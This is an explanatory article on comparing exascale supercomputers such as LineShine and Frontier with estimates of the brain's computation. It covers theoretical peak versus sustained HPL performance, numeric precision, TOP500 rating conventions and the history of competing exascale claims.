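# Comparing exascale supercomputers with estimates of the brain's computation: peak and sustained performance

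## What is being compared

An exascale supercomputer performs at least a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second on a standard test. The latest TOP500 list (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, has five such machines: LineShine in China, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora in the United States, and JUPITER Booster in Germany. Journalists, engineers and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare these machines with the human brain, and many conclude that computer hardware has matched or surpassed it.

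The usual argument divides a supercomputer's peak speed by an estimate of the brain's computation. LineShine, the fastest of the five, has a theoretical peak of 2.736 × 10^18 operations per second, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). A common estimate for the brain is 10^15 operations per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) judged that this rate is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. He based this mainly on counts of the brain's connections and signals. By this calculation, LineShine equals about 2,700 brains.

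LineShine's 2.736 × 10^18 operations per second is a ceiling that no real program reaches, and it applies to arithmetic of one particular precision. The brain's 10^15 sits in the middle of a wide range. Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, which would make LineShine equal to anywhere from 270,000 brains down to 27. He also left a chance of up to 10% that the task takes more than 10^21, in which case LineShine would fall short of a single brain by a factor of more than 360. A blog post from NIST, the US standards agency, puts the brain at 10^18 operations per second, which would make LineShine equal to fewer than three brains. The comparison also assumes that an "operation" means the same thing for the computer and the brain, and that arithmetic is the limiting resource.

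### The machine

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation, with a set of significant digits multiplied by a base raised to some power. The more bits (binary digits) a format has, the more exactly it can represent a number. The 64-bit format, FP64 or "double precision", holds about sixteen decimal digits. FP16 holds about three, and FP8 and FP4 hold fewer still. Physical modelling and engineering simulation have traditionally relied on FP64, while AI developers train and run their models with lower-precision or whole-number arithmetic, as Xinhua, China's state news agency, explained in *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). Hardware can usually work faster on shorter numbers, so one machine can have several peak ratings, and a rating is hard to interpret unless its precision is given. The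 TOP500 ranking uses FP64.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. The two are easy to confuse because journalists use "exaflop", "exaflops" and "exaFLOPS" more or less interchangeably, nearly always for a rate, while AI researchers often quote a total. For example, training the image classifier ResNet-152 took about 10^19 FLOP, according to a figure Carlsmith cites. A machine running at LineShine's peak would do that many operations in under four seconds.

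A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. Live Science's *Chinese supercomputer leapfrogs best US machines to be ranked world's fastest* puts a home computer's performance at roughly 5 teraFLOP/s. The common estimate of the brain's performance, one petaFLOP/s, therefore equals that of about 200 home computers, and LineShine's peak equals that of more than half a million.

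A supercomputer is a large number of separate computers, or nodes, that work on one problem together. LineShine has 22,680 nodes. Each contains two processors with 304 cores each, according to *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a brain simulator for this machine. A core is a unit that carries out its own stream of instructions. The peak of one node is about 120.6 teraFLOP/s in FP64, so the peak of all 22,680 is about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is the headline figure.

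In many other large machines, each node has a general-purpose processor (CPU) for scheduling and control and an accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), for most of the arithmetic. Aurora pairs Intel Xeon processors with Intel GPU accelerators, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). LineShine has no GPUs, and its processors have built-in units for matrix arithmetic.

Arithmetic units can work only on numbers that memory or the network has delivered to them. Each LineShine processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory in the same package, with a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second, and another 256 gigabytes of slower memory. An FP64 number takes up eight bytes, so the fast memory of a whole node can deliver about 10^12 numbers per second, while the node's arithmetic units can perform about 120 × 10^12 operations per second. The node's network links, at 1.6 terabits per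 second, can bring in only about 25 billion numbers per second. Most of the arithmetic units therefore sit idle unless a program uses each number many times after it arrives.

A machine's theoretical peak is the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit worked in every clock cycle. Its sustained performance is the rate a program achieves over its run, which depends on the program. LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, about 80% of its peak, on High Performance Linpack (HPL), the test behind the TOP500 ranking, which solves a large dense system of linear equations. On HPCG, a test that solves a sparse system and depends mainly on memory speed, it reached 22 petaFLOP/s, or 0.8% of peak. The HPL score is the sustained performance of one unusually favourable program, though press reports, such as Xinhua's, tend to call it the machine's sustained performance. If a brain is taken to perform 1 petaFLOP/s,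 LineShine equals 2,700 brains at its theoretical peak and 22 at its HPCG rate.

### The brain

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. Incoming signals change the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and produce a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the points where the neuron meets other cells. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and change the voltage of the receiving neuron, making that neuron more or less likely to spike.

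Modellers usually summarise the expected size and direction of that push in one number per synapse, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and neuroscientists call these changes synaptic plasticity. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event, and most estimates of the brain's computation start by counting these events.

Round numbers are enough for most comparisons:

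| Quantity | Round number |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 10^14 or more |
| Average firing rate | near 1 spike per second per neuron |
| Power | 20 watts |

These figures are not equally certain. A study of adult male brains, cited by Carlsmith, found 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells. Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* gives about 100 trillion (10^14) synapses, or a little over a thousand per neuron, but older estimates in Carlsmith's survey run to 10^15 and even 10^16. The firing rate is even less certain. The physicist Max Tegmark used about one spike per second in 2017, while earlier writers assumed ten or a hundred, and Carlsmith thought many of the rates in this literature were too high. With 10^14 synapses and one spike per second, the brain handles about 10^14 synaptic events each second. The figure for the brain's power use comes from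 NIST. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, about two million times as much.

This account of the neuron also omits chemical signals that spread through the tissue and affect whole groups of neurons, electrical signals that some cells exchange directly, and the non-neuronal cells called glia, which may take part in processing. Nobody knows how much of this a computer model would have to include to behave as the brain does, so the published estimates differ enormously.

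None of these processes is a FLOP. The brain has no number format and executes no arithmetic instructions, so every brain estimate is a figure for a computer that would stand in for the brain. Carlsmith says explicitly that the estimates do not assume the brain does anything resembling floating-point arithmetic, and uses an analogy to explain. Suppose a town has a steel bridge and wants to build another out of bricks. The town can sensibly ask how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. NIST's statement that the brain performs "the equivalent of an exaflop" is unclear for the same reason, unless someone specifies what the stand-in computer must do and how closely it must copy the brain's way of doing it.

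Because 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of what is enough to match the brain, rather than what is necessary, a slower machine might still match it with a more efficient method. Carlsmith also assumes enough memory and communication to keep all the arithmetic busy, and counts the operations actually performed by the program standing in for the brain. The comparable figure for a machine is therefore its sustained performance on that kind of program, but the naive division uses its peak performance.

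### Raw arithmetic, simulation and thought

"As powerful as a human brain" can mean that a machine can do as much raw arithmetic as a brain, that it could simulate a brain, or that it could think as well as one. Headline writers confuse these meanings. For example, the Asharq Al-Awsat headline *First Human Supercomputer in 2024* described DeepSouth, a machine under development at Western Sydney University, as human. The article itself first claimed that the brain processes the equivalent of an exaflop, then described a computer that could simulate networks at this scale.

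The claim about raw arithmetic is the only one that the division addresses, and it inherits every uncertainty in the brain estimate.

Whether a machine could simulate a brain depends on what counts as a simulation. Feng and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, so a machine has already done it if matching the brain's size is enough. Their neurons follow the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, which reduces each cell to a voltage that rises and falls with its inputs, drains away and triggers a spike at a threshold. Brain scans determined how many neurons each region received and how strongly the regions connect. The program drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses from statistical distributions, because no map of a whole human brain's wiring exists. The synapses never change, so the network cannot learn through them.

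Tangermann's headline, *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, refers to a similar project in Germany. The team at the Jülich Research Centre had shown that a spiking network on JUPITER could match the cerebral cortex in its number of neurons and connections. In the same article, Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain."

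A machine thinks as well as a brain if, given the same inputs, it produces outputs as good as a person's. Carlsmith used this standard, with examples such as solving a complex software problem within an hour, and set aside whether such a machine would be conscious. To meet this standard, a machine needs the right software as well as enough FLOP/s, and Carlsmith warned that the software might be very hard to create. In machine learning, training a model also takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image, a billionth of the computation used to train it.

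A machine could in principle do everything a person can do without simulating a single neuron. Max Schons, who led a recent report on brain emulation, observes in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that large language models reproduce certain aspects of human behaviour without using the brain's architecture. Simulating a nervous system also takes more than computing power. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of contexts. A shortage of FLOP/s is a poor explanation, because 302 neurons is a tiny network for any modern computer. A lack of measurements is a better one, since researchers still struggle to record what individual synapses and ion channels do. The Allen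 Institute's article, from May 2026, describes basic models that cover nearly all the neurons of the worm and the fruit fly, and puts human brain emulation a few decades away. It was published a month before LineShine entered the TOP500 list, but the obstacles it describes include gaps in knowledge that a faster machine would not fill.

### The order of the work

A comparison that avoids these confusions goes through seven steps.

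1. Rate the machine. Find its theoretical peak and its HPL score, and make sure that both belong to the machine in question.
2. Discount the peak. Replace it with the rate that a program of the relevant kind sustains, which on LineShine could be 80% of peak or less than 1%.
3. Match precision. An FP64 rating and a rating for FP8 or FP4 measure different work, and the brain's stand-in may need less precision than a physics simulation does.
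4. Choose a brain estimate. Decide whether the stand-in has to perform the brain's tasks or reproduce its mechanisms, and to what level of detail, and keep the whole range of the estimate.
5. Match units. Published figures for the brain come in synaptic events, bits and "calculations" as well as FLOP, and each needs converting before the division.
6. Test the result against the brain simulations that researchers have run on these machines.
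7. Conclude, with a range of values, and only for the claim that the evidence concerns: raw arithmetic, simulation or thought.

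## Working out a machine's peak and its Linpack score

A machine's theoretical peak (Rpeak) is the product of three numbers:

peak = number of cores × FLOP per core per cycle × clock rate

A processor works in fixed time steps called clock cycles, and its clock rate is the number of cycles per second. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of Intel's Itanium 2, an old chip that ran at 1.5 GHz (1.5 billion cycles per second) and could complete four floating-point operations per cycle. Its peak was therefore 6 gigaFLOP/s. This figure, which TOP500 calls a "paper computation", can be worked out without running a program.

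For LineShine, the TOP500 entry gives 13,789,440 cores and a clock rate of 1.55 GHz, but not the number of operations per cycle. That number follows from the design of the node, whose 608 cores share a peak of 120.6 teraFLOP/s. Dividing 120.6 × 10^12 by 608 and then by 1.55 × 10^9 gives 128 FLOP per core per cycle. The whole machine then comes to:

13,789,440 × 128 × 1.55 × 10^9 = 2.736 × 10^18 FLOP/s

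This matches the listed peak. The core count also equals 22,680 nodes times 608, so the rating covers every node.

The rate of 128 operations per cycle is high for a CPU core and comes from the matrix unit. Each core of LineShine's processor, the LX2, has a vector unit, which applies one instruction to a row of numbers, and a matrix unit, which works on small blocks. The figure fits a matrix unit that, each cycle, multiplies every number in one row of eight FP64 numbers by every number in another and adds the 64 products to 64 running totals. Most of the field, including the HPC Challenge suite of supercomputer tests, counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, which gives 64 × 2 = 128.

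Jack Dongarra, the computer scientist who introduced the Linpack benchmark, describes the rest of the design in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). Each processor's 304 cores form eight clusters of 38, and the cores in a cluster share 28.5 megabytes of cache, a small and very fast memory for numbers in current use. The machine has about 13 petabytes of main memory, but only about 1.5 petabytes is the fast kind. A network with four layers of switches connects the nodes, and a message takes about a microsecond to cross a single hop.

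### Why the same hardware can have several peaks

Each of the three numbers in the formula can be chosen in more than one way. The number of operations per cycle depends on which arithmetic units are included. *Ozaki Scheme II* (2025), a paper on matrix multiplication, lists 34 teraFLOP/s for the ordinary FP64 units of an Nvidia Hopper GPU and 67 teraFLOP/s for its matrix units. A program that cannot arrange its work as matrix multiplication can reach at most the lower figure.

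TOP500's peak ratings do not all follow the same convention. El Capitan's rating works out at about 63 teraFLOP/s for each of its MI300A chips, which is close to the 61 that the manufacturer, AMD, advertises for the chip's vector units and about half the 123 it advertises for the matrix units. LineShine's rating includes its matrix units in full.

The clock rate is equally uncertain, because many processors can run above their base rate for a while if they have enough cooling and power. TOP500 (2026) calculates its peaks from the CPU's advertised clock rate and tells readers to allow for the higher "turbo" rate when they judge a machine's efficiency. Frontier's rated peak has risen faster than its core count. According to TOP500's *Frontier*, the machine had 8,699,904 cores and a peak of 1,679.82 petaFLOP/s in November 2023. In June 2024 it had the same number of cores and a peak of 1,714.81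 petaFLOP/s. By November 2024 the core count had risen by 4% and the peak by 20%, to 2,055.72 petaFLOP/s. A higher assumed clock rate would explain the difference, since the entry lists the same chips throughout.

HPC6, an Italian machine with the same AMD processors and GPUs as Frontier, is still rated the older way. Its peak is 193 gigaFLOP/s per core and Frontier's is 227, although the two machines sustain almost the same rate per core on Linpack.

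The core count can refer to the whole machine or to part of it. In November 2024, TOP500 listed El Capitan with 11,039,616 cores and a peak of 2,746 petaFLOP/s. The current entry has 11,340,000 cores and 2,821 petaFLOP/s. The peak per core is the same in both entries, but the current one covers more of the machine. Dividing a score by a peak is therefore valid only if both refer to the same cores.

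### What HPL does

HPL solves a system of n linear equations with n unknowns, written Ax = b, where A is an n × n table of coefficients (a matrix), x is the list of unknowns and b is the list of right-hand sides. The matrix is dense, meaning almost none of its entries are zero.

HPL solves equations by elimination, the method taught in school. For example, given 4x + 2y = 8 and 2x + 3y = 8, subtracting half of the first equation from the second leaves 2y = 4, so y = 2. Substituting this into the first equation gives x = 1. HPL does this for tens of millions of equations at once, in five steps.

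1. Fill the memory. The program generates a pseudo-random matrix and deals it out to the nodes in small blocks, in rotation, a layout that HPC Challenge's *Base Results* calls block-cyclic. The rotation keeps all the nodes busy as the unsolved part of the matrix shrinks. As a rule of thumb, TOP500 suggests a matrix that takes up 80% of memory.
2. Factorise the matrix. Elimination splits A into two triangular matrices, L and U. U holds the reduced equations (4x + 2y and 2y in the example) and L holds the multipliers (the half). Before each elimination, the program finds the largest remaining entry in the column and moves its row to the top. Without these exchanges, known as partial pivoting, the program might divide by a tiny number and magnify the rounding errors.
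3. Solve for the unknowns. The last equation in triangular form has only one unknown, the equation above it has two, and so on, so the program can work backwards through the list.
4. Check the error. The program computes Ax − b, which would be zero for a perfect answer, and scales it by n, by the size of the numbers involved and by the rounding error of FP64 arithmetic. The result should be around 1. A value far above 100 suggests that the answer is wrong.
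5. Divide the operation count by the time. The count is fixed at (2/3)n^3 plus some much smaller terms, whatever the machine actually did. The best rate that a machine achieves is its Rmax.

The factor of 2/3 comes from the second step. After eliminating k unknowns, the program updates (n − k) × (n − k) entries, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each. That makes 2(n − k)^2 operations, and summing this over k from 1 to n gives approximately (2/3)n^3.

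Frontier's record run used n = 24,837,120. The matrix has n^2 entries, or about 6.17 × 10^14, which occupy 4.9 petabytes at eight bytes each. According to Dongarra's report, Frontier has 9.6 petabytes of memory, about half of it on the GPUs, so the matrix just about fits in GPU memory. The operation count is (2/3) × (2.4837 × 10^7)^3, or 1.02 × 10^22 FLOP. At Frontier's score of 1.353 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the run took about 7,550 seconds, or two hours and six minutes.

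LineShine solved a larger system, with n = 37,647,359. The matrix took up 11.3 petabytes, nearly eight times the capacity of the machine's fast memory, so most of it had to be stored in slower memory. The run needed 3.56 × 10^22 FLOP and lasted about four and a half hours.

### Why HPL runs so close to peak

The work in HPL grows with n^3, while the data grow only with n^2. LineShine performed about 25 million operations for every entry in its matrix. With so much work per number, occasional waits for memory and the network slow a program only a little, provided it uses each number many times while that number is close to the arithmetic units.

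HPL keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data by working in blocks. It factorises a narrow strip of columns, called a panel, then uses the result to update everything to the right of the panel in one large matrix multiplication. Multiplying two b × b blocks means reading 2b^2 numbers and performing 2b^3 operations, so each number is used in b multiplications. LineShine's nodes can do about 120 operations in the time their fast memory takes to deliver one number, so blocks a few hundred numbers wide are enough to keep the units supplied from that memory.

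TOP500's FAQ warns that very small blocks can cut performance "by a large factor", because the processor hardly reuses any data, and that very large blocks leave some nodes idle. Good sizes for the blocks that HPL distributes are nearly always between 32 and 256.

The panels are difficult because each one involves searching columns for the largest entry, exchanging rows between nodes and other small tasks that have to happen in order. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues, 2023) describes how AMD's version of HPL divides the work on machines like Frontier. The GPUs do the large multiplications, all the CPU cores work on the panels, and the program overlaps much of the communication with other work.

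Most of this overhead grows more slowly than n^3, so it matters less with a larger matrix. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest computer in the world from 2002 to 2004, reached 35.6 teraFLOP/s with n = 1,041,216, which was 87% of its peak. With n = 265,408 it reached only half that rate. Teams therefore fill as much memory as they can with the matrix, and an HPL score measures a machine's speed on a problem of the size that suits it best.

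### How the five exascale machines compare

TOP500 reported no changes in the top ten between June and November 2026, so these are the current figures:

| Machine | Rpeak (petaFLOP/s) | Rmax (petaFLOP/s) | HPL share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% |
| El Capitan | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% |
| Frontier | 2,056 | 1,353 | 66% |
| Aurora | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% |
| JUPITER Booster | 1,226 | 1,000 | 82% |

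Much of the spread in the last column comes from how TOP500 rates the machines' peaks rather than how well they run. HPC6 reaches 79% of its peak and Frontier 66%, with the same chips. If Frontier's peak were rated at the same value per core as HPC6's, it would be about 1,750 petaFLOP/s and Frontier would reach 77% of it, which would close nearly all of the gap between the two machines.

JUPITER's Linpack score is 82% of its peak, partly because that peak is probably rated conservatively. The peak is about 52 teraFLOP/s for each of its roughly 23,500 superchips (a CPU and a GPU in one package). That is more than the GPU's ordinary units can deliver but less than the 67 teraFLOP/s its matrix units can reach, so the rating probably assumes that the matrix units run well below their maximum clock rate. If the peak counted 67 teraFLOP/s per GPU, JUPITER's share would fall to about 63%. El Capitan's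 64% would fall to about a third if its rating included the matrix units at the speed AMD advertises. LineShine's 80% is more impressive than either, because its peak already counts the matrix units in full.

Aurora's 51% is at least partly due to a different cause, which is that the run didn't use the whole machine. When Intel announced the score in 2024, it said the run had used 9,234 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes, but TOP500's peak covers all of them. Measured against the peak of the nodes used, Aurora reached about 59%, still the lowest of the five.

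Larger machines also tend to reach a smaller share of their peak, because more nodes mean more messages and more waiting. The effect is easiest to see in machines with the same chips and the same rating per core. Portage is a small machine with El Capitan's chips and about 1% of its cores. TOP500 lists it at 24.5 of 32.1 petaFLOP/s, or 76% of peak. HPC7, an Italian machine with about 30% of El Capitan's cores, reaches 66%, and El Capitan reaches 64%. The pattern for Frontier is similar. The small test system in TOP500's *Frontier TDS* reached 83%, about six points more than Frontier would reach with HPC6's rating per core.

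LineShine does not fit this pattern, since it has the most cores and one of the highest shares of peak. Its very large matrix must help, because the machine does more arithmetic for each delay. Its design may help too, since a machine without separate accelerators does not have to move data between a CPU and a GPU. Fugaku, the other CPU-only machine in the top ten, reaches 82%. But two machines are not much evidence, and JUPITER does just as well with GPUs.

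For these reasons, the fraction of peak that one machine reaches on HPL is a poor guide to the fraction another will sustain. Rmax is safer to use in a comparison, because it reflects the clock rate the chips actually reached and does not depend on which arithmetic units were counted toward the peak.

### The rules, and the question of emulation

Entrants may rewrite the software and choose any value of n, but TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires the program to use the factorisation described above, with partial pivoting, and to perform (2/3)n^3 double-precision operations plus terms of order n^2. The rule explicitly excludes several shortcuts.

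Strassen's method multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the usual procedure, with the number growing roughly as n^2.8 instead of n^3. HPL divides a fixed operation count by the time taken, so a team that used Strassen's method would get credit for operations its machine never performed. According to the FAQ, the numerical error can also be 10 to 100 times greater.

TOP500 also bars programs that solve the system in lower precision and then refine the answer until it is accurate to 64 bits. Supercomputer centres can submit scores from these programs to a separate ranking, HPL-MxP.

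Finally, the rule excludes emulation, in which a program assembles an FP64 result from many low-precision operations. This exclusion has become important because chip designers now give much more space to the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, report that Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 33 teraFLOP/s of native FP64 performance, while Nvidia quotes 200 teraFLOP/s for emulated FP64 matrix multiplication. Counting emulation could therefore make the chip's rating six times as high.

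TOP500 forbids "methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software using integer arithmetic". That covers the best-known form of emulation, which uses 8-bit integers. But Świrydowicz and colleagues also tested a form that uses FP8, a floating-point format, which the wording does not mention. The ban on refining a low-precision answer does not clearly apply either, because this kind of emulation builds each product to the required accuracy directly. The rule's intent is clearer. TOP500 says in its guidelines for entrants that the restrictions exist to make the numbers comparable across all computers, and a score from emulated arithmetic would not be comparable with earlier ones. The organisers should still close the gap in the wording before somebody submits such a score.

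*Ozaki Scheme II* mentions an experiment that emulated the large matrix multiplications in HPL and compared the result with native FP64. A whole run would speed up less than sixfold because, as Świrydowicz and colleagues point out, HPL also contains important parts that are not matrix multiplication. In their largest test, emulated multiplication also needed about three times as much memory as native multiplication, which could leave an HPL run with less room for its matrix. These researchers all work for AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, so they have an interest in showing the limits of emulation, but the rule and the memory figures do not depend on their opinion of it.

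It helps to check whether a new machine's "FP64" figure is native or emulated before comparing it with estimates for the brain, because an emulated peak applies only to matrix multiplication.

### Is HPL a good ranking?

The best argument for HPL is that its results go back further than those of all but a few other measures of computing. TOP500 has published its list since 1993, using the same basic problem throughout. The fastest 1993 run in its FAQ reached 124.5 gigaFLOP/s, on a Japanese machine called the Numerical Wind Tunnel. LineShine is nearly 18 million times as fast, and the comparison is meaningful because both machines did the same kind of work to the same accuracy.

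HPL also corrects the peaks that most overstate a machine's performance. Aurora's peak is 1.6 times that of JUPITER, but their HPL scores differ by about 1%. The scores are hard to fake, because each run must produce a correct solution, and the organisers check a random sample of entries with the sites and disqualify machines built mainly to do well on the test.

TOP500 says that HPL does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can", and advises users in its FAQ to measure their own applications. Most scientific applications are very different from HPL. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that large dense matrix multiplications dominate less than 10% of supercomputing work. On the memory-limited HPCG test, all the exascale machines with submitted results, including LineShine, reach less than 1% of peak.

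The list also has gaps, because entry is voluntary. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the United States imposed trade restrictions on several of its supercomputing organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer ending El Capitan's reign* names two machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, that specialists have long believed to be exascale systems. Both have appeared in scientific papers but never on the list. AI systems are a bigger and growing gap. Only 27 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest ever. According to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, the organisers' explanation is that more and more new hardware is going into large AI clusters. The top of the TOP500 is therefore no longer a reliable guide to the world's largest computers.

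Some critics object to the ranking's effect on supercomputer buyers. In the best-known protest, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois chose not to submit its new Blue Waters machine to the list in 2012, although its peak of more than 10 petaFLOP/s would have put it among the leaders. William Kramer, one of the project's managers, argued that Linpack is a poor guide to how a machine performs on real scientific work. He also thought the list encourages centres to spend money on arithmetic units that would be better spent on memory, storage and the network. The US National Science Foundation, which paid for Blue Waters, had asked for a machine that could sustain a petaFLOP/s on real applications, and the team reported its results on those instead.

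Kramer's objection is strong against using HPL to choose a machine, but weaker against using it to describe one, as long as the reader knows that the score is close to the best that any program will achieve. Using Rmax for a brain comparison still means assuming that a machine doing the brain's work would spend its time multiplying large, dense matrices.

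## Checking what an exascale claim refers to

Between 2018 and 2022, five organisations or research groups made conflicting claims about which computer first reached exascale, mostly because they counted different things. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee named its Summit machine in 2018. In 2020, the scientists behind Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, named their network, and the Japanese institute RIKEN named Fugaku. A trade publication named two machines in China in 2021, and TOP500 named Frontier in 2022.

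Four questions usually settle what such a claim refers to:

- At what precision did the computer do the arithmetic?
- Which program was it running?
- Did somebody measure the rate, or calculate it from the hardware's specifications?
- Does the figure describe one machine or many separate ones?

The benchmark behind an exascale claim can change a brain comparison several-fold. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) reports that when Frontier entered the ranking, it scored 1.102 exaFLOP/s on HPL and 6.86 exaFLOP/s on HPL-AI, a mixed-precision test now called HPL-MxP. If a brain performs 1 petaFLOP/s, Frontier equalled about 1,100 brains by its HPL score and nearly 6,900 by its HPL-AI score.

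### The record on HPL

If an exascale claim has to be a published measurement of one machine running HPL in FP64, Frontier was the first exascale machine, at 1.102 exaFLOP/s in TOP500's *June 2022* (2022). Aurora followed two years later with 1.012 exaFLOP/s, although its engineers were still commissioning it, according to TOP500's *June 2024* (2024). El Capitan became the third, with 1.742 exaFLOP/s in TOP500's *November 2024* (2024).

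JUPITER Booster, the first exascale machine on the list from outside the United States, reached 1.000 exaFLOP/s in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). LineShine entered the list in first place with 2.198 exaFLOP/s in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). The November 2026 list added no exascale machines. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that 27 systems on that list were new, or 5.4% of the entries. The June 2020 list had 51 new systems, a record low at the time.

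These are the dates when TOP500 published each score, and a machine may have reached exascale months earlier. Scores also change as operators add hardware and improve software. Frontier's score rose by 23%, to 1.353 exaFLOP/s, between June 2022 and November 2024, so a comparison that uses "Frontier's speed" should give the date of the list.

The exascale threshold has no technical significance. If JUPITER had run a thousandth slower, it would have missed the threshold, but no user would have noticed the difference. El Capitan is also classed as exascale, with a score 1.8 times JUPITER's.

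### Exascale at lower precision

Feldman's *Record-Breaking Exascale Application Selected as Gordon Bell Finalist* (2018) reported that Summit's HPL score in September 2018 was 122.3 petaFLOP/s, out of an FP64 peak of 187.7 petaFLOP/s, or about 0.2 exaFLOP/s. But a genomics program called CoMet had already reached 1.88 "exaops" on Summit in June, and it later reached 2.36, about nineteen times the HPL score. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Computing science teams honored for advances in combating opioid addiction* (2018) calls CoMet the first code to break the exascale barrier.

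CoMet looks for correlations between pairs of genetic variants across a large population. The Oak Ridge team rearranged this work to suit the tensor cores in Summit's GPUs, matrix units that Nvidia designed for deep learning. These cores mix FP16 and FP32 arithmetic, and at that precision Summit's theoretical peak was more than 3 exaops. Despite the lower precision, the 1.88-exaop run gave the same results as earlier 64-bit calculations on Titan, the laboratory's previous machine. CoMet therefore performed more than 10^18 useful operations per second four years before Frontier, but at lower precision than the 64-bit operations that HPL counts.

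Oak Ridge reports a "peak throughput" of 2.36 exaops for CoMet, meaning the highest rate the program reached while it ran. This differs from both the machine's theoretical peak and an HPL score, which is an average over the whole run. "Exaops" is also a vaguer unit than exaFLOP/s, because an "operation" may be an integer operation or a floating-point operation of any length.

In June 2020, Fugaku scored 1.421 exaFLOP/s on HPL-AI, a standard mixed-precision benchmark. RIKEN's *Japan’s Fugaku gains title as world’s fastest supercomputer* (2020) describes this as the first exascale rating on any list. The HPL-AI score was 3.4 times Fugaku's HPL score of 415.5 petaFLOP/s. The advantage per node was slightly larger, because RIKEN used fewer nodes for the HPL-AI run.

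In its commentary on the June 2022 list, TOP500 wrote that Fugaku's theoretical peak was above one exaFLOP/s and that there was therefore a case for calling it an exascale machine too. The table below that commentary lists Fugaku's peak as 537 petaFLOP/s. The figures differ because the table gives the FP64 peak, while the commentary refers to lower precision. TOP500 (2020) had said that Fugaku's peak exceeded one exaFLOP/s "in single or further reduced precision", meaning FP32 or below, but the 2022 commentary left out those words. A reader who assumed that the commentary referred to FP64 would have overstated Fugaku's FP64 peak by a factor of nearly two.

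Changing the precision also changes which machine is fastest. Aurora has less than half of LineShine's HPL score, but it reached 10.6 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne’s Aurora supercomputer breaks exascale barrier* (2024). LineShine reached 7.92 exaFLOP/s and entered that ranking in fourth place. Some machines are exascale only on the mixed-precision test. insideHPC's *TOP500* reported in November 2025 that SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan scored 3.3 exaFLOP/s on it. CHIE-4 was not in that month's HPL top ten, where the tenth-placed machine scored 0.24 exaFLOP/s.

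### Adding up many computers

Folding@home runs small pieces of protein simulation on volunteers' computers. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. The project announced on 25 March 2020 that it had passed an exaFLOP/s. A week earlier its total had been 470 petaFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* (2020).

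In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) estimated a rate of 1.01 exaFLOP/s rather than measuring it. They counted the processors that took part within a three-day window, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores, and assumed a speed for each. Their assumption was cautious, since they treated every device as slower than a card released before 2015.

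Other ways of counting gave quite different totals. AnandTech (2020) reported more than 1.5 exaFLOP/s on the day of the announcement, but that figure included every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, whether or not it was still switched on. The total also depended on the unit. For the Windows computers alone, the project's statistics showed 0.68 exaFLOP/s in one column and 1.38 in another, headed "x86 TFLOPS". The second column counts the operations an ordinary PC processor would have needed for the same work, which can be more than a GPU performs. This "equivalent" figure has the same weakness as the equivalents people quote for the brain.

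The precision was also lower than in HPL. If the GPUs had done all the work, 1.01 exaFLOP/s would come to 3.6 teraFLOP/s each. That is a reasonable FP32 speed for a good gaming card from about 2014, but many times its FP64 speed. Zimmerman and colleagues compare their total with Summit's peak, which they put at a fifth of Folding@home's. Their figure for Summit is an FP64 rating, so the comparison overstates Folding@home's advantage.

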